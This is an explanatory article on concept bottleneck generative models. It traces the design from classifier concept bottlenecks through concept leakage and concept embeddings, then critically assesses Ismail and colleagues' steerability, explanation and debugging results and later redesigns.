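# Concept Bottleneck Generative Models

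## What is a concept bottleneck, and why put one in a generative model?

A concept bottleneck generative model is a neural network that generates images or other data and has one internal layer set aside for concepts, which are named properties, such as "smiling" or "red", that a person can recognise in an output. A user of a network that generates faces, for example, may want to know whether it represents smiling at all, or to make a given face smile without changing the rest of it. An ordinary generator has no obvious place to do either, because nobody has assigned meanings to the numbers in its internal layers. To build a concept bottleneck, developers choose a list of concepts in advance, label training images with them, and train one layer to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether each concept is present. This layer is called the concept bottleneck layer, or CB layer, and each estimate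 is called a concept probability. The rest of the network builds the image from the CB layer's output, so a user can read the value for "smiling" or overwrite it to change the image. Overwriting a value in this way is called an intervention.

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) first described the design in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, presented at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. The full paper (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024), published under the same title at the ICLR conference, keeps the layer but drops one of the workshop version's three extra training terms. Four of the five authors worked at the biotechnology company Genentech. The fifth, Julius Adebayo, was at Guide Labs, which later applied the idea to language models. In their opening example, an expert wants to find out whether a protein generator has captured heat stability and toxicity, and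 then to adjust both properties in the proteins it generates.

### The classifier behind the idea

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the older idea of a concept bottleneck for classifiers, before it was applied to generative models. The paper's imagined user is a radiologist who grades knee arthritis. Its network has two parts. The first, *g*, maps an x-ray *x* to a list of concept values, such as the presence of bone spurs or the narrowing of the joint space. The second, *f*, maps those values to a grade, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)) and *f* never receives the x-ray. A developer can convert an ordinary network with little change, by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for each unit that differs from its concept's label.

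Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits *g* to the concept labels and, separately, fits *f* to the true concept values.
- Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to the values that *g* predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising the error on the final label plus λ times the error on the concepts. A small λ favours the final label and a large one favours the concepts.

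On 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts, the joint and sequential models predicted severity, on a scale from 0 to 3, with a root mean square error of 0.418. The error was 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for a standard network without concept training, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy there. It did reduce accuracy on a second task, identifying 200 bird species from photographs by way of 112 attributes such as wing colour. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of birds and the other two bottleneck models about 24%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

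In exchange, an expert can correct the model partway through. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the ones radiologists had recorded, then letting *f* recompute the grade. Correcting two concepts out of ten cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, which is consistent with its *f* having been trained only on true values. In one joint model, with λ set at 0.01, the concept units no longer corresponded closely to the concepts they were named after, and replacing their values with the correct ones slightly increased the error.

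### Concept leakage

That drift is an instance of a wider problem called concept leakage, in which the concept representation carries information to the output beyond what the concept's name describes. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives perhaps the simplest demonstration. A model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", with every 4 and 5 removed from the data. Both concepts were therefore always false, and a classifier that knew only this could do no better than chance, 50%, but the model reached 69%.

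The graded values explain this. A concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for that concept, so one digit might score 0.02 on "is a 4" and another 0.2, though neither is a 4. An image's scores on two such concepts roughly locate it among all the others, and a second network can use that location to predict whether the digit is odd or even. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept part first, without the odd-or-even labels, so joint training cannot be the only cause.

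Joint training seems to make things worse. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, returned to the knee x-rays and gave each model a single concept. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint model had an error between 0.44 and 0.50. It could not have done so well from the concept alone, so its one unit must have carried other information about the x-ray. The errors of independent and sequential models were much closer to those of the true-value predictor.

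Leakage undermines the model's explanations. If the arthritis grade depends on "bone spurs" and on unnamed information carried with it, then "the model predicted severe arthritis because of bone spurs" is partly false. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) therefore treats the loss of interpretability as dependent on the amount of leakage. In a face generator, leakage could cause switching on "smiling" to also change the person's age or hair.

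### From single numbers to vectors

One number per concept is also a narrow channel. If the list of concepts omits something that the label depends on, a strict bottleneck either loses it or lets it through as leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widened the channel by giving each concept a vector. From the input, their network computes two vectors per concept, *v*⁺ for the concept's presence and *v*⁻ for its absence. A scoring function takes both and returns the concept probability *p*. The layer then passes on the mixture

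*v* = *p* · *v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) · *v*⁻

which is the concept embedding. Suppose that *p* is 0.1 and an expert can see that the concept is in fact present. The expert sets *p* to 1, and the layer passes on *v*⁺ alone instead of a mixture that is nine-tenths *v*⁻. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also made such replacements at random during training, with a probability of 0.25 for each concept, so that the later part of the network would respond to them in use.

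The gains were largest where the concept list was incomplete. On one synthetic task, the vectors were up to 45% more accurate than single numbers. On a set of celebrity photographs with six concepts and 256 classes, the model was 5% more accurate than a network trained without concepts. The experiment also included a simpler remedy, a hybrid that keeps the single numbers and adds unlabelled units beside them. The hybrid was accurate too, but interventions on its concepts had little effect on its predictions, presumably because the label predictor relied on the unlabelled units.

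The vectors probably don't prevent leakage. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the embeddings for "has white wings", birds with and without white wings formed two clusters, and within each cluster birds of the same species lay close together. They consider this a richer representation of the concept. By the definition above it is also leakage, because the embeddings carry information about species that is not part of the concept "has white wings". Ismail and colleagues adopted this two-vector layer for their generators and acknowledge that CB layers leak and that leakage makes steering harder.

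### What changes in a generator

Ismail and colleagues put the layer into three families of generative model.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which estimates whether an image is real or generated. In the simplest version, described in Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the two play a zero-sum game in which the generator's loss is the discriminator's gain. The CB layer goes at the generator's input.

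*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has an encoder that maps an image to a range of plausible short codes and a decoder that maps a code back to an image. To make a new image, the VAE decodes a randomly drawn code. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* makes the CB layer the first layer of the VAE's decoder.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) added noise to training images in a thousand small steps and trained a network to reverse the process. The network is a U-Net, which compresses the image, processes the compact form in a middle block, and then expands it. The CB layer comes right after the middle block.

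All three thus have a point where a compact internal representation is about to become an image. The concept list is harder to carry over from a classifier. In the bird task, 112 attributes are nearly enough to identify the species, so the classifier can ignore everything else in the photograph, but a generator has to produce the whole image. Even if the list for a face includes hair colour, eye colour and skin tone, no list will cover the lighting, the background and the shape of the jaw. Ismail and colleagues therefore add an unknown channel, an unlabelled part of the bottleneck for whatever the known concepts (the ones on the list) leave out.

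Koh and colleagues had already raised this difficulty for classifiers. They considered adding a side channel from the input straight to the label to compensate for incomplete concept lists, but warned that it would prevent clean interventions on a single concept, because the channel might also carry information about that concept. The weak interventions in the hybrid classifier of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues are consistent with this warning. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that adding an unlabelled unit did not stop leakage. In a toy task with one concept missing from the list, the unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes held information about the labelled ones. A classifier with a good concept list can do without such a channel, but a generator needs one, so the design depends on keeping the unknown channel separate from the known concepts.

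An intervention also means something different in a generator. In the knee model, it corrects a concept's value to match the x-ray, and we can check whether the prediction improved by comparing it with the recorded grade. A face generated from noise has no correct value for smiling before the user asks for a smile, so someone or something has to judge whether the generated face has one.

### The case against the alternatives

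Developers could instead train the generator without a bottleneck and inspect it afterwards, which is called a post-hoc method. The usual choice is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal activations. If a probe can detect smiling in a face generator's activations, then those activations contain information about smiling, but Ismail and colleagues object that this does not show that the generator uses it.

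Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language processing, supports the objection. A probe is trained separately from the model under study, so its success shows that the model's activations correlate with a property, but not whether the property affects the model's output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, which Ismail and colleagues cite, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) reach a milder conclusion. The networks they examined passed tests of whether their concepts were grounded, modular and reusable, but important questions about causality remained open.

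Koh and colleagues add that even with an accurate probe, the user does not know how to alter the activations so that only one concept changes. Their probes were also less accurate than the bottleneck models, with an average concept error of 0.68 on the knee x-rays, compared with about 0.53.

The objection is strongest against probes used alone. Belinkov also reviews studies that alter a model's representations to look for causal effects, which is the right kind of test. A CB layer with an unknown channel needs that test too. A high concept probability for "smiling" shows that the layer represents the concept, but the later part of the generator might still use the unknown channel to draw the mouth, and we can find out only by intervening.

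Another alternative is disentanglement, which trains a model so that each of its internal factors varies independently of the others, in the hope that one will represent smiling and another hair length. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work without labels or built-in assumptions. If smiling and hair length are independent and follow the same bell curve, rotating their two axes by 45 degrees gives a new pair that is also independent, although each new axis mixes smiling with hair length. A suitably adjusted generator produces exactly the same faces from the new pair, so nothing in the images favours one pair over the other. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. They found that random seeds and settings mattered more than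 the choice of method, and that they could not identify the good models without labels.

Ismail and colleagues cite this theorem, which is about whether the factors can be recovered at all, for the slightly different claim that nobody can guarantee disentangled factors will be interpretable to people. The claim is still sound, and *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) argues for it more directly. Some of the factors that produce an image have no meaning for a human observer, so a model could separate them perfectly and still be uninterpretable.

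A user who only wants smiling faces could use a conditional generator, which is simpler and takes the wanted label as an extra input. Ismail and colleagues argue that such a model learns to produce an image from a label, but not to estimate the label from its own internal state. When the result is wrong, the user therefore has no concept probability to check.

### GlanceNets, an earlier bottleneck in a VAE

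Marconato and colleagues combined a concept bottleneck with a generative model before Ismail and colleagues did, in their 2022 work on GlanceNets. A GlanceNet has the encoder and decoder of a VAE and divides the code between them into two parts. One part holds the concepts, is trained with labels, and is the only part that a classifier may use. The other holds "opaque" factors that serve only to reconstruct the image, much like the unknown channel in Ismail and colleagues' design. Marconato and colleagues tested GlanceNets as classifiers, where the decoder helps to shape the concepts, and measured how well the learned concepts matched the true ones. GlanceNets beat ordinary concept bottleneck classifiers on that measure in 13 of 15 comparisons. Ismail and colleagues instead made steering the output the main test, and extended the bottleneck to GANs and diffusion models. They also dropped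 the requirement, which GlanceNets try to meet, that every concept be separated from every other, and separated only the known concepts, as a group, from the unknown channel.

Ismail and colleagues suggest that the GlanceNets approach to disentanglement and alignment could remedy the leakage in their own models, but the evidence for this is thin. Marconato and colleagues measured leakage in a variant of the digit test, training on only 4s and 5s and testing on the other digits. On their scale, where 0% means guessing at random, an ordinary bottleneck classifier scored about 28% and a GlanceNet about 2%. But the GlanceNet also has a filter that rejects unfamiliar images. It rejected about 85% of the test images, and each rejected image counted as a random guess. Without the filter, leakage rose to around 30%. A generator that starts from random noise has no input image to reject, so it has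 no obvious counterpart to the filter, which accounted for most of the reduction in leakage.

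## How is the layer built, trained and used to steer?

In Ismail and colleagues' generators, the part of the network before the CB layer produces a vector *h* (a list of numbers), which the rest of the network would normally turn into an image. The CB layer replaces *h* with one vector for each known concept and one more for everything else.

### One vector through the layer

For each of the *k* known concepts, the layer works as in the classifiers of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. It computes a presence vector *w*⁺ and an absence vector *w*⁻ from *h*, each of length *m*, and a small scoring network turns the pair into the concept probability ĉ. The concept embedding is again the mixture

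*w* = ĉ · *w*⁺ + (1 − ĉ) · *w*⁻

For the unknown channel, Ismail and colleagues compute another vector from *h*. This vector, the unknown embedding, has no label or probability. The layer joins all the vectors end to end, so the rest of the generator receives *m*(*k* + 1) numbers.

As an invented example, take a single concept, "smiling", with embeddings of length 2. Suppose that for some face, *w*⁺ = (2, 0), *w*⁻ = (0, 1) and ĉ = 0.2. The concept embedding is then 0.2 × (2, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.4, 0.8). If the unknown embedding is (2, −1), the layer passes on (0.4, 0.8, 2, −1).

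To make the face smile, a user sets ĉ to 1. The concept embedding becomes (2, 0), and the layer passes on (2, 0, 2, −1). Setting ĉ to 0.5 would make the concept embedding (1, 0.5) and should produce a fainter smile. The intervention does not change *h* or the unknown embedding, so the rest of the face should stay the same.

In general, an intervention adds (new ĉ − old ĉ) × (*w*⁺ − *w*⁻) to the concept embedding, which in this example is 0.8 × (2, −1) = (1.6, −0.8). If the embeddings also carry information about the person's age, the intervention leaves the age unchanged only when *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ carry that information equally, because the subtraction then cancels it. Otherwise, the intervention changes the age along with the smile.

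For a concept with several categories, such as artistic style, the layer computes one vector per category and mixes them in proportion to their probabilities. Ismail and colleagues found that this worked better when they pushed the probabilities towards a single category. A continuous concept has only one vector, so there is nothing to mix and an intervention needs an additional encoder to turn the chosen value into a vector.

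### Placement, and the GAN's extra encoder

In a VAE, the CB layer is the first layer of the decoder, and *h* is the latent code sampled for the image. In an ordinary GAN, the layer supplies the generator's input. But StyleGAN, a widely used GAN for faces, has a mapping network that transforms the random input and a synthesis network that receives the transformed input at every layer and generates the image. Ismail and colleagues put the CB layer between the two networks so that every layer of the synthesis network receives the concept embeddings.

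The GAN also needs an encoder, which ordinary GANs lack. Training the concept probabilities requires vectors paired with correct labels, but a GAN's generator starts from random noise, and labels such as "is smiling" exist only for real photographs. Ismail and colleagues therefore use an encoder, as in a VAE, to map each labelled photograph to a range of vectors. They draw a vector from that range, pass it through the CB layer, and compare the resulting probabilities with the photograph's labels. The training loss also penalises the encoder when its vectors stray from the distribution of ordinary noise, which should let a user generate new images from noise alone after training.

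In the diffusion model, the CB layer sits after the U-Net's middle block, which is harder to justify. A standard U-Net has skip connections that copy detail from its compressing half to its expanding half, bypassing the middle block. Ismail and colleagues do not describe removing these connections, so information can probably reach the image without passing through the CB layer.

### The three losses

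Ismail and colleagues train the whole network at once to minimise

*L* = *L*_task + α*L*_con + β*L*_orth

where α and β set the weight of the two added terms.

The task loss, *L*_task, is the model family's usual loss. For a VAE this is the image reconstruction error plus a penalty on the encoder, for a diffusion model it is the denoising error, and for a GAN it is the adversarial loss. It rewards realistic images but does not measure whether the layer's numbers mean anything.

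The concept loss, *L*_con, trains each probability ĉ to match its label. It is the binary cross-entropy, −ln ĉ when the concept is present and −ln(1 − ĉ) when it is absent. For a smiling face, the loss is 1.61 if ĉ is 0.2 and 0.22 if ĉ is 0.8. Labelling every training image is laborious, and Ismail and colleagues show that it isn't necessary. They dropped the concept loss for unlabelled images and kept the other two terms. With labels on about 20% of the images, their GAN was as steerable as with labels on all of them.

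The orthogonality loss, *L*_orth, is meant to keep the unknown channel from duplicating the known concepts. For each image, it averages the absolute cosine similarity between the unknown embedding and each concept embedding. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so training pushes the unknown embedding towards a right angle with each concept embedding.

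### What each part contributes

The steerability test measures how often an intervention succeeds. Ismail and colleagues first trained separate classifiers on real images to recognise each concept, with an accuracy of at least 98%. For each concept, they then generated images from random noise until they had 1,000 in which the classifier did not detect the concept. They switched the concept on, regenerated the images from the same noise, and ran the classifier again. Steerability is the share of these images in which the classifier now detected the concept.

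*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* tests what happens when one part of the design is missing. The test uses CB-GAN, the GAN version of the model, trained on celebrity photographs with eight concepts.

| Version of CB-GAN | Average steerability (%) |
|---|---|
| Full design | 25.6 |
| Without the orthogonality loss | 19.9 |
| Without the unknown embedding | 16.5 |
| Without the concept loss | 11.0 |

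The concept loss matters most, since without it nothing connects the part of the layer reserved for "smiling" with smiles. Oddly, steerability was still 11.0% without it. Some of the 1,000 starting images were presumably close to the classifier's threshold, where any change could alter the classification. If so, part of the full design's 25.6% may come from the same effect.

Removing the unknown embedding damaged the images as well. FID rose to 44.1, whereas the StyleGAN2 version of the design scored 9.1 on the same photographs. With only eight concepts, the generator has no separate embedding for the background or the shape of the face, so the concept embeddings have to encode them. That would also explain the loss of steerability, because switching "smiling" on then changes whatever else its embedding encodes. Experiments on classifiers in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based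 Models* fit this account, since removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The test counts an intervention as a success when the smile appears, even if the person's hair and age change too. Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, also checked the concepts that they had not meant to change. They put a bottleneck into a VAE that generates small organic molecules, with concepts such as the presence of a particular ring of atoms. In one version with ten concepts, switching a concept on succeeded in 32% of cases, and the other concepts kept their values only 55% of the time. Two unrelated molecules would agree on about half of the concepts, because each concept was present in roughly half of the molecules. The interventions therefore often changed other concepts too, although this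 bottleneck used a plain network instead of paired embeddings.

Balaji and colleagues also studied a cause of failure that has little to do with the layer. Overwriting one value leaves the other concepts unchanged, and the resulting combination may be absent from the training data or chemically impossible. They instead found the real combination that contained the wanted concept and differed from the current one in the fewest values, then set all the values to match it. With 35 concepts, the success rate for switching a concept on rose from 18% to 32%. The share of other concepts that kept their values fell from 71% to 49%, perhaps partly because the procedure changes some of them on purpose. The same problem could arise in a face generator with "smiling" and "high cheekbones", which tend to occur together.

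### Orthogonal is not independent

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the orthogonality loss as encouraging the unknown channel to encode information distinct from the known concepts, but the loss does not guarantee this. For example, let *s* be 1 for a smiling face and −1 for any other, and suppose the concept embedding is (*s*, 0) and the unknown embedding is (0, *s*). Their cosine similarity is zero for every face, so the orthogonality loss is zero, yet either embedding alone is enough to tell whether the face is smiling.

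Ismail and colleagues introduce the loss to prevent the unknown embedding from being a transformation of the known ones. In this example, the unknown embedding is the known one rotated by 90 degrees, which the loss does not penalize. The later part of the generator could draw the mouth entirely from the unknown embedding. An intervention would then replace (−1, 0) with (1, 0), leave (0, −1) in place, and change nothing in the image. The concept probability would still be accurate. The penalty is also easy to satisfy when embeddings have many entries, because two randomly chosen vectors are then nearly at right angles.

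The orthogonality loss also doesn't ensure that the concept and unknown embeddings stay orthogonal after an intervention, because it applies to the mixture *w*, not to *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ separately. In the worked example, the unknown embedding (2, −1) is orthogonal to the original mixture, (0.4, 0.8). After the user sets ĉ to 1, the concept embedding becomes (2, 0), and its cosine similarity with the unknown embedding is 0.89.

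The loss still seems to discourage some duplication in practice, since steerability fell by 5.7 points when Ismail and colleagues removed it. But the ablation does not measure how much information about smiling remains in the unknown embedding. Mahinpei and colleagues tried a related remedy in classifiers, concept whitening, which removes correlations between concept representations. The representations still carried much more information than the concepts themselves. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) lists side channels around the concepts as a separate source of leakage, because they let information reach the prediction directly.

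### What the concept embeddings carry

The vectors in the known half of the layer can encode more than their concepts. Both *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ are functions of *h*, which differs from face to face. When a user sets "smiling" to 1, the layer passes on the vector it computed for this face rather than a fixed vector for smiling, and that vector may also encode age, hair or lighting. The concept loss doesn't prevent this, because it constrains only the probability that the scoring network computes from the pair. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) identifies this as a basic flaw of concept bottlenecks in general, because training requires each part of the layer to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other things.

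Letting the embedding vectors vary with the face could help the generator draw the right smile, since a smile looks different on a child and on an old man. But the unknown channel could carry the same information without interfering with interventions on "smiling".

The best measurements come from classifiers that use the same paired vectors. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports that stronger concept supervision removed leaked information from the probabilities but increased the information the vectors held about other concepts. No tested setting both improved concept learning and reduced this kind of leakage. In the bird task, accuracy stayed about the same when up to 90% of the concepts were removed, so most of the information about species must have reached the classifier by some route other than the concepts' values.

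The same experiments also showed an effect that may matter more for steering. On two of five data sets, vectors that matched the truth carried more information about the final label than those that did not. The vector *w*⁺ matches the truth for a smiling face but not for an unsmiling one. An expert who corrects a classifier always selects the matching vector, but a user who switches on a smile in an unsmiling face selects *w*⁺, which does not match. During training, a low ĉ gives that vector almost no weight, so it hardly affects the image, and neither the task loss nor the orthogonality loss does much to shape it. No one seems to have measured this effect in a generator, but it could be one reason why most interventions in the CB-GAN test failed.

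Balaji and colleagues also suspect leakage. When they changed one concept at a time, their bottleneck did not consistently steer better than a conditional generator. They plan to replace its plain concept network with paired embeddings, which may well respond better to interventions but, given the results from classifiers, are unlikely to fix the leakage.

### Redesigns

One response is to limit how much information the concepts can carry. In *A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models*, Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues (2026) object that existing generators use soft concepts, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and compute them deterministically from the model's internal state. Their Variational Hard Concept Bottleneck estimates a probability for each of a set of binary variables and converts the estimates into hard concepts, which are either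 0 or 1.

Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 removes the kind of leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in their digit test, because scores of 0.02 and 0.2 both become 0. Each rounded concept can carry at most one bit, so eight of them can distinguish only 256 kinds of face. A generator with so few concepts needs another source of information for the rest of the image, and rounding does not by itself stop that source from duplicating the concepts.

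The probabilistic form also lets a user specify the concepts first and generate directly from them. In the original CB layer, the embeddings come from *h*, so a user needs an *h* before changing any concepts. The user can draw one at random and overwrite every probability, but the embeddings being mixed still come from an *h* drawn without regard to those choices. Martínez-García and colleagues also propose a broader set of steerability tests, including switching concepts off as well as on, and report that their layer steers consistently better on them. Balaji and colleagues took their check on the other concepts from this work.

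*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation*, presented at ICLR 2026, moves the bottleneck from inside the network to the representation being denoised. It argues that a layer inside the network suits models that produce an image in one pass, such as GANs, better than diffusion models, which run the same network over many steps. At the early steps the image is almost pure noise, so the layer may have little to base a concept probability on. The proposed method, CBDiffuse, builds on latent diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed representation of the image rather than from its pixels. It reserves channels of that representation for concepts, so every denoising step works on them directly, and it trains them with a procedure called concept masking. The paper reports better steering than earlier methods on photographs of celebrities and birds. Because the concepts are part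 of what the model denoises, skip connections can't bypass them as they can a layer in the middle of a U-Net.

*CoCo-Bot* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) drops the unknown channel. It leaves a trained StyleGAN2 unchanged and learns an energy function for each concept, a score that falls as the generator's internal vector fits the concept better. To combine or negate concepts, it adds the energies with positive or negative weights and moves the vector towards a lower total. It matched the wanted concepts in 75.7% of cases, against 74.4% for an earlier post-hoc method with an unknown channel, and the two had almost the same FID (9.74 and 9.77). But the vector starts as random noise, and eight concepts cannot determine a whole face, so much of the image must still come from numbers that no concept describes.

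## Does it steer, explain and debug as reported?

Ismail and colleagues compared each bottleneck generator with conditional generators of the same family. They trained the models on CUB, a set of bird photographs, with ten concepts, and on Celeb-A, a set of celebrity photographs, first with eight concepts and then with all 40 in the data set. For the ten and the eight, they chose the concepts that came closest to appearing in half the photographs. The table gives average steerability in percent. Where a family had two conditional models, it shows the better score.

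| Model | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-GAN | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Conditional GAN | 18.5 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| CB-Diffusion | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Conditional diffusion | 2.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| CB-VAE | 10.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Conditional VAE | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The bottleneck does better in all nine comparisons, but the abstract's claim that it is sometimes ten times more effective is generous. The largest gap in the table is about ninefold, for VAEs on birds, and the CB-VAE score there varied widely over three runs (10.7 ± 4.6). Ismail and colleagues also cite diffusion models on birds, where the ratio is 5.5. The ratio exceeds ten only when CB-GAN, with 40 concepts, is compared with ACGAN, the weaker of the two conditional GANs, which scored 1.2%.

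"Concept Bottleneck Generative Models" also concludes that conditional models get dramatically worse as the number of concepts grows. This holds for the GANs, since ACGAN fell from 9.2% with eight concepts to 1.2% with 40. But the conditional VAE hardly changed, and the two conditional diffusion models lost at most about two points.

All of these scores are low in absolute terms. Even CB-GAN's 25.6% means that about three in four interventions failed to produce the concept. A generator that has learned the photographs well should produce each of the eight balanced face concepts in about half of its images, so a user who wants a smile could replace an unsmiling face with another random one and succeed nearly half the time. Intervening is meant to keep the rest of the face, but steerability does not measure whether it does.

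Success rates also varied widely between concepts. CB-GAN succeeded in 53.7% of cases for "male", 30.5% for "wavy hair" and 25.8% for "smiling", but in only 9.8% for "high cheekbones" and 8.2% for "mouth open". ACGAN did better on the last two, with 11.8% and 13.5%. On the four concepts other than "male", CB-GAN averaged 18.6% and ACGAN 12.0%. High cheekbones and an open mouth often accompany a smile, so switching on one of them while "smiling" stays off requires an unusual face. That can't fully explain the low scores, because CB-VAE scored about the same on "mouth open" as on "male".

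The paper also tests switching on several concepts at once. CB-GAN scored higher than ACGAN with one concept (29.3% to 7.5%) and three (31.0% to 25.0%), but lower with four (32.9% to 40.6%) and five (36.0% to 55.0%). The bottleneck VAE and diffusion models scored higher than their conditional counterparts throughout.

Every model scored higher with five concepts than with one, although five changes should be harder to make. For several of the conditional models, the score grew roughly in proportion to the number of concepts. This would happen if an image counted as a success when at least one of the requested concepts appeared, but Ismail and colleagues do not explain how they combined the concepts. It is safer to compare models at a given number of concepts than to treat the rising scores as evidence of better control.

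### What the layer costs

Adding the layer barely changed image quality. On Celeb-A, FID rose from 9.0 to 9.1 for StyleGAN2 and from 9.1 to 9.3 for the diffusion model, and improved from 8.4 to 8.2 for the VAE. On birds, it rose from 16.4 to 16.7 for StyleGAN2. Ismail and colleagues computed these scores from 40,000 random images per model, without interventions, so they don't show whether steering damages an image. For GANs, the quality scores also come from CB-StyleGAN2, while the steerability scores come from a different network, CB-GAN.

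The need for labels is a more serious drawback. CB-GAN needed labels on only about 20% of its training images, but for Celeb-A that is about 40,000 photographs. Ismail and colleagues did not test partial labelling on the VAE or the diffusion model.

"Concept Bottleneck Generative Models" tests whether the design scales by training a diffusion model with 155 concepts on part of LAION, a large collection of images from the web. The concepts were artistic styles, famous people and fictional characters, each with at least 2,500 images. The model was trained first on this subset and then on 15,500 more images, 100 per concept, prepared with a recipe from earlier work on image editing. Training took 240 GPU hours in total. In the published examples, a scene changes from one artistic style to another while its objects stay in place. This is evidence that steering can work at this scale, but there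 is no steerability score for the model, so we don't know how often it works.

### Does a concept probability explain the image?

Ismail and colleagues use the concept probabilities to explain why a model generated a particular image. They display the most probable concepts beside the image and treat them as the most important to it.

Concept Bottleneck Generative Models tested steering by generating 50 random images, intervening on two concepts in each, and judging whether each intervention was visible. For the VAE trained on Celeb-A, the concepts were "male" and "smiling", because a person can judge both by eye. For a diffusion model trained on coloured handwritten digits, they were one colour and one digit picked at random. The images matched the interventions in 87% of cases for the VAE and 96% for the diffusion model.

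The 87% in the visual test is hard to reconcile with the automated test, where interventions on the same kind of model, CB-VAE, succeeded in 14.3% of cases for "male" and 19.4% for "smiling". The automated test used only images that lacked the concept, whereas the visual test used random images. If some interventions set a concept to the value it already had, they would have counted as matches without changing anything. The judges also knew which answer to expect, and they may have accepted a fainter smile than the classifier did.

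Either way, the test measures whether interventions work, not whether a high probability marks an important concept. A concept's probability estimates whether the concept is present. Suppose a face has a probability of 0.02 for "smiling". The layer then passes on almost pure *w*⁻, the absence vector, which may be what makes the generator draw a closed, neutral mouth. "Smiling" could therefore matter a great deal to this image but rank last by probability. Conversely, a high probability for "mouth open" could have no effect if the generator draws the mouth from the unknown channel instead.

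A better measure of importance would be how much the image changes when a user flips only that concept. The CB layer makes this easy to compute, which is an advantage over a model without one. But this measure requires an intervention for each concept, and a chart of probabilities can't replace it.

A bottleneck's probabilities can also be wrong about whether a concept is present. Balaji and colleagues could check this exactly in their molecule generator, because their concepts are structural features that software can detect with certainty. Their bottleneck's concept values matched the generated molecules 62% to 71% of the time, depending on the concept list, so a chemist who relied on them would be misled about roughly a third of the concepts. Guessing would be right about half the time for a balanced concept.

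### Finding faults

Ismail and colleagues tested debugging by damaging the training labels. In one experiment, they trained one model on correct labels and another on random ones, using CB-GAN for coloured digits and the diffusion model for faces. The models trained on random labels never predicted the concepts better than chance on held-out images. In a second experiment, they randomised only the labels for "red". The concept loss for "green" fell normally during training, while the loss for "red" stayed high. The distribution of concept probabilities in generated images also showed that the model had failed to learn "red".

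A developer who watches these curves can therefore identify a concept that was never learned. This result is useful but expected, because no network can predict random labels for unseen images. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels would have exposed the problem too. The experiment also does not test whether the generator uses a concept that the layer has learned.

The other debugging experiment used consistently wrong labels. Text-to-image models often produce a cup with something in it when prompted for an empty one. Ismail and colleagues generated 1,000 images of an "empty cup" with Stable Diffusion XL and kept the ones that contained water. They added images of filled cups to the LAION data under the label "empty" and swapped the labels of two painters, Vincent van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade. They then trained a bottleneck diffusion model with four concepts: "empty", "cup" and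 the two painters.

As expected, switching on "Thomas Kinkade" produced pictures in the style of Van Gogh, and switching on "empty" produced cups that were not empty. The concept loss would not have revealed either fault, since a network can learn swapped labels as easily as correct ones. A person has to compare the image with the concept values. In the painter example, the experimenters had just set the high value for "Thomas Kinkade" themselves, so the chart added nothing to what they could see in the picture. A user of an ordinary text-to-image model could notice the same mismatch between a prompt and its result.

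The layer helps narrow down the cause. When an ordinary model draws a full cup, it may have ignored the word "empty" or learned a wrong meaning for it. If a bottleneck model draws a full cup while assigning "empty" a high probability, it more likely learned a wrong meaning, and the labels are the obvious place to look. But Ismail and colleagues already knew where the faults were, and they did not test whether the layer would help someone else find them faster. They also did not plant other kinds of fault, such as a concept that leaks into another or a generator that bypasses the layer.

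### Two post-hoc rivals

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni et al., 2025) proposes two methods that leave a trained generator unchanged. The first is a concept bottleneck autoencoder, a small network inserted into the generator. It translates the generator's internal vector into concepts and then back into a vector the rest of the generator can use. Training it requires no real photographs and few or no human-made concept labels.

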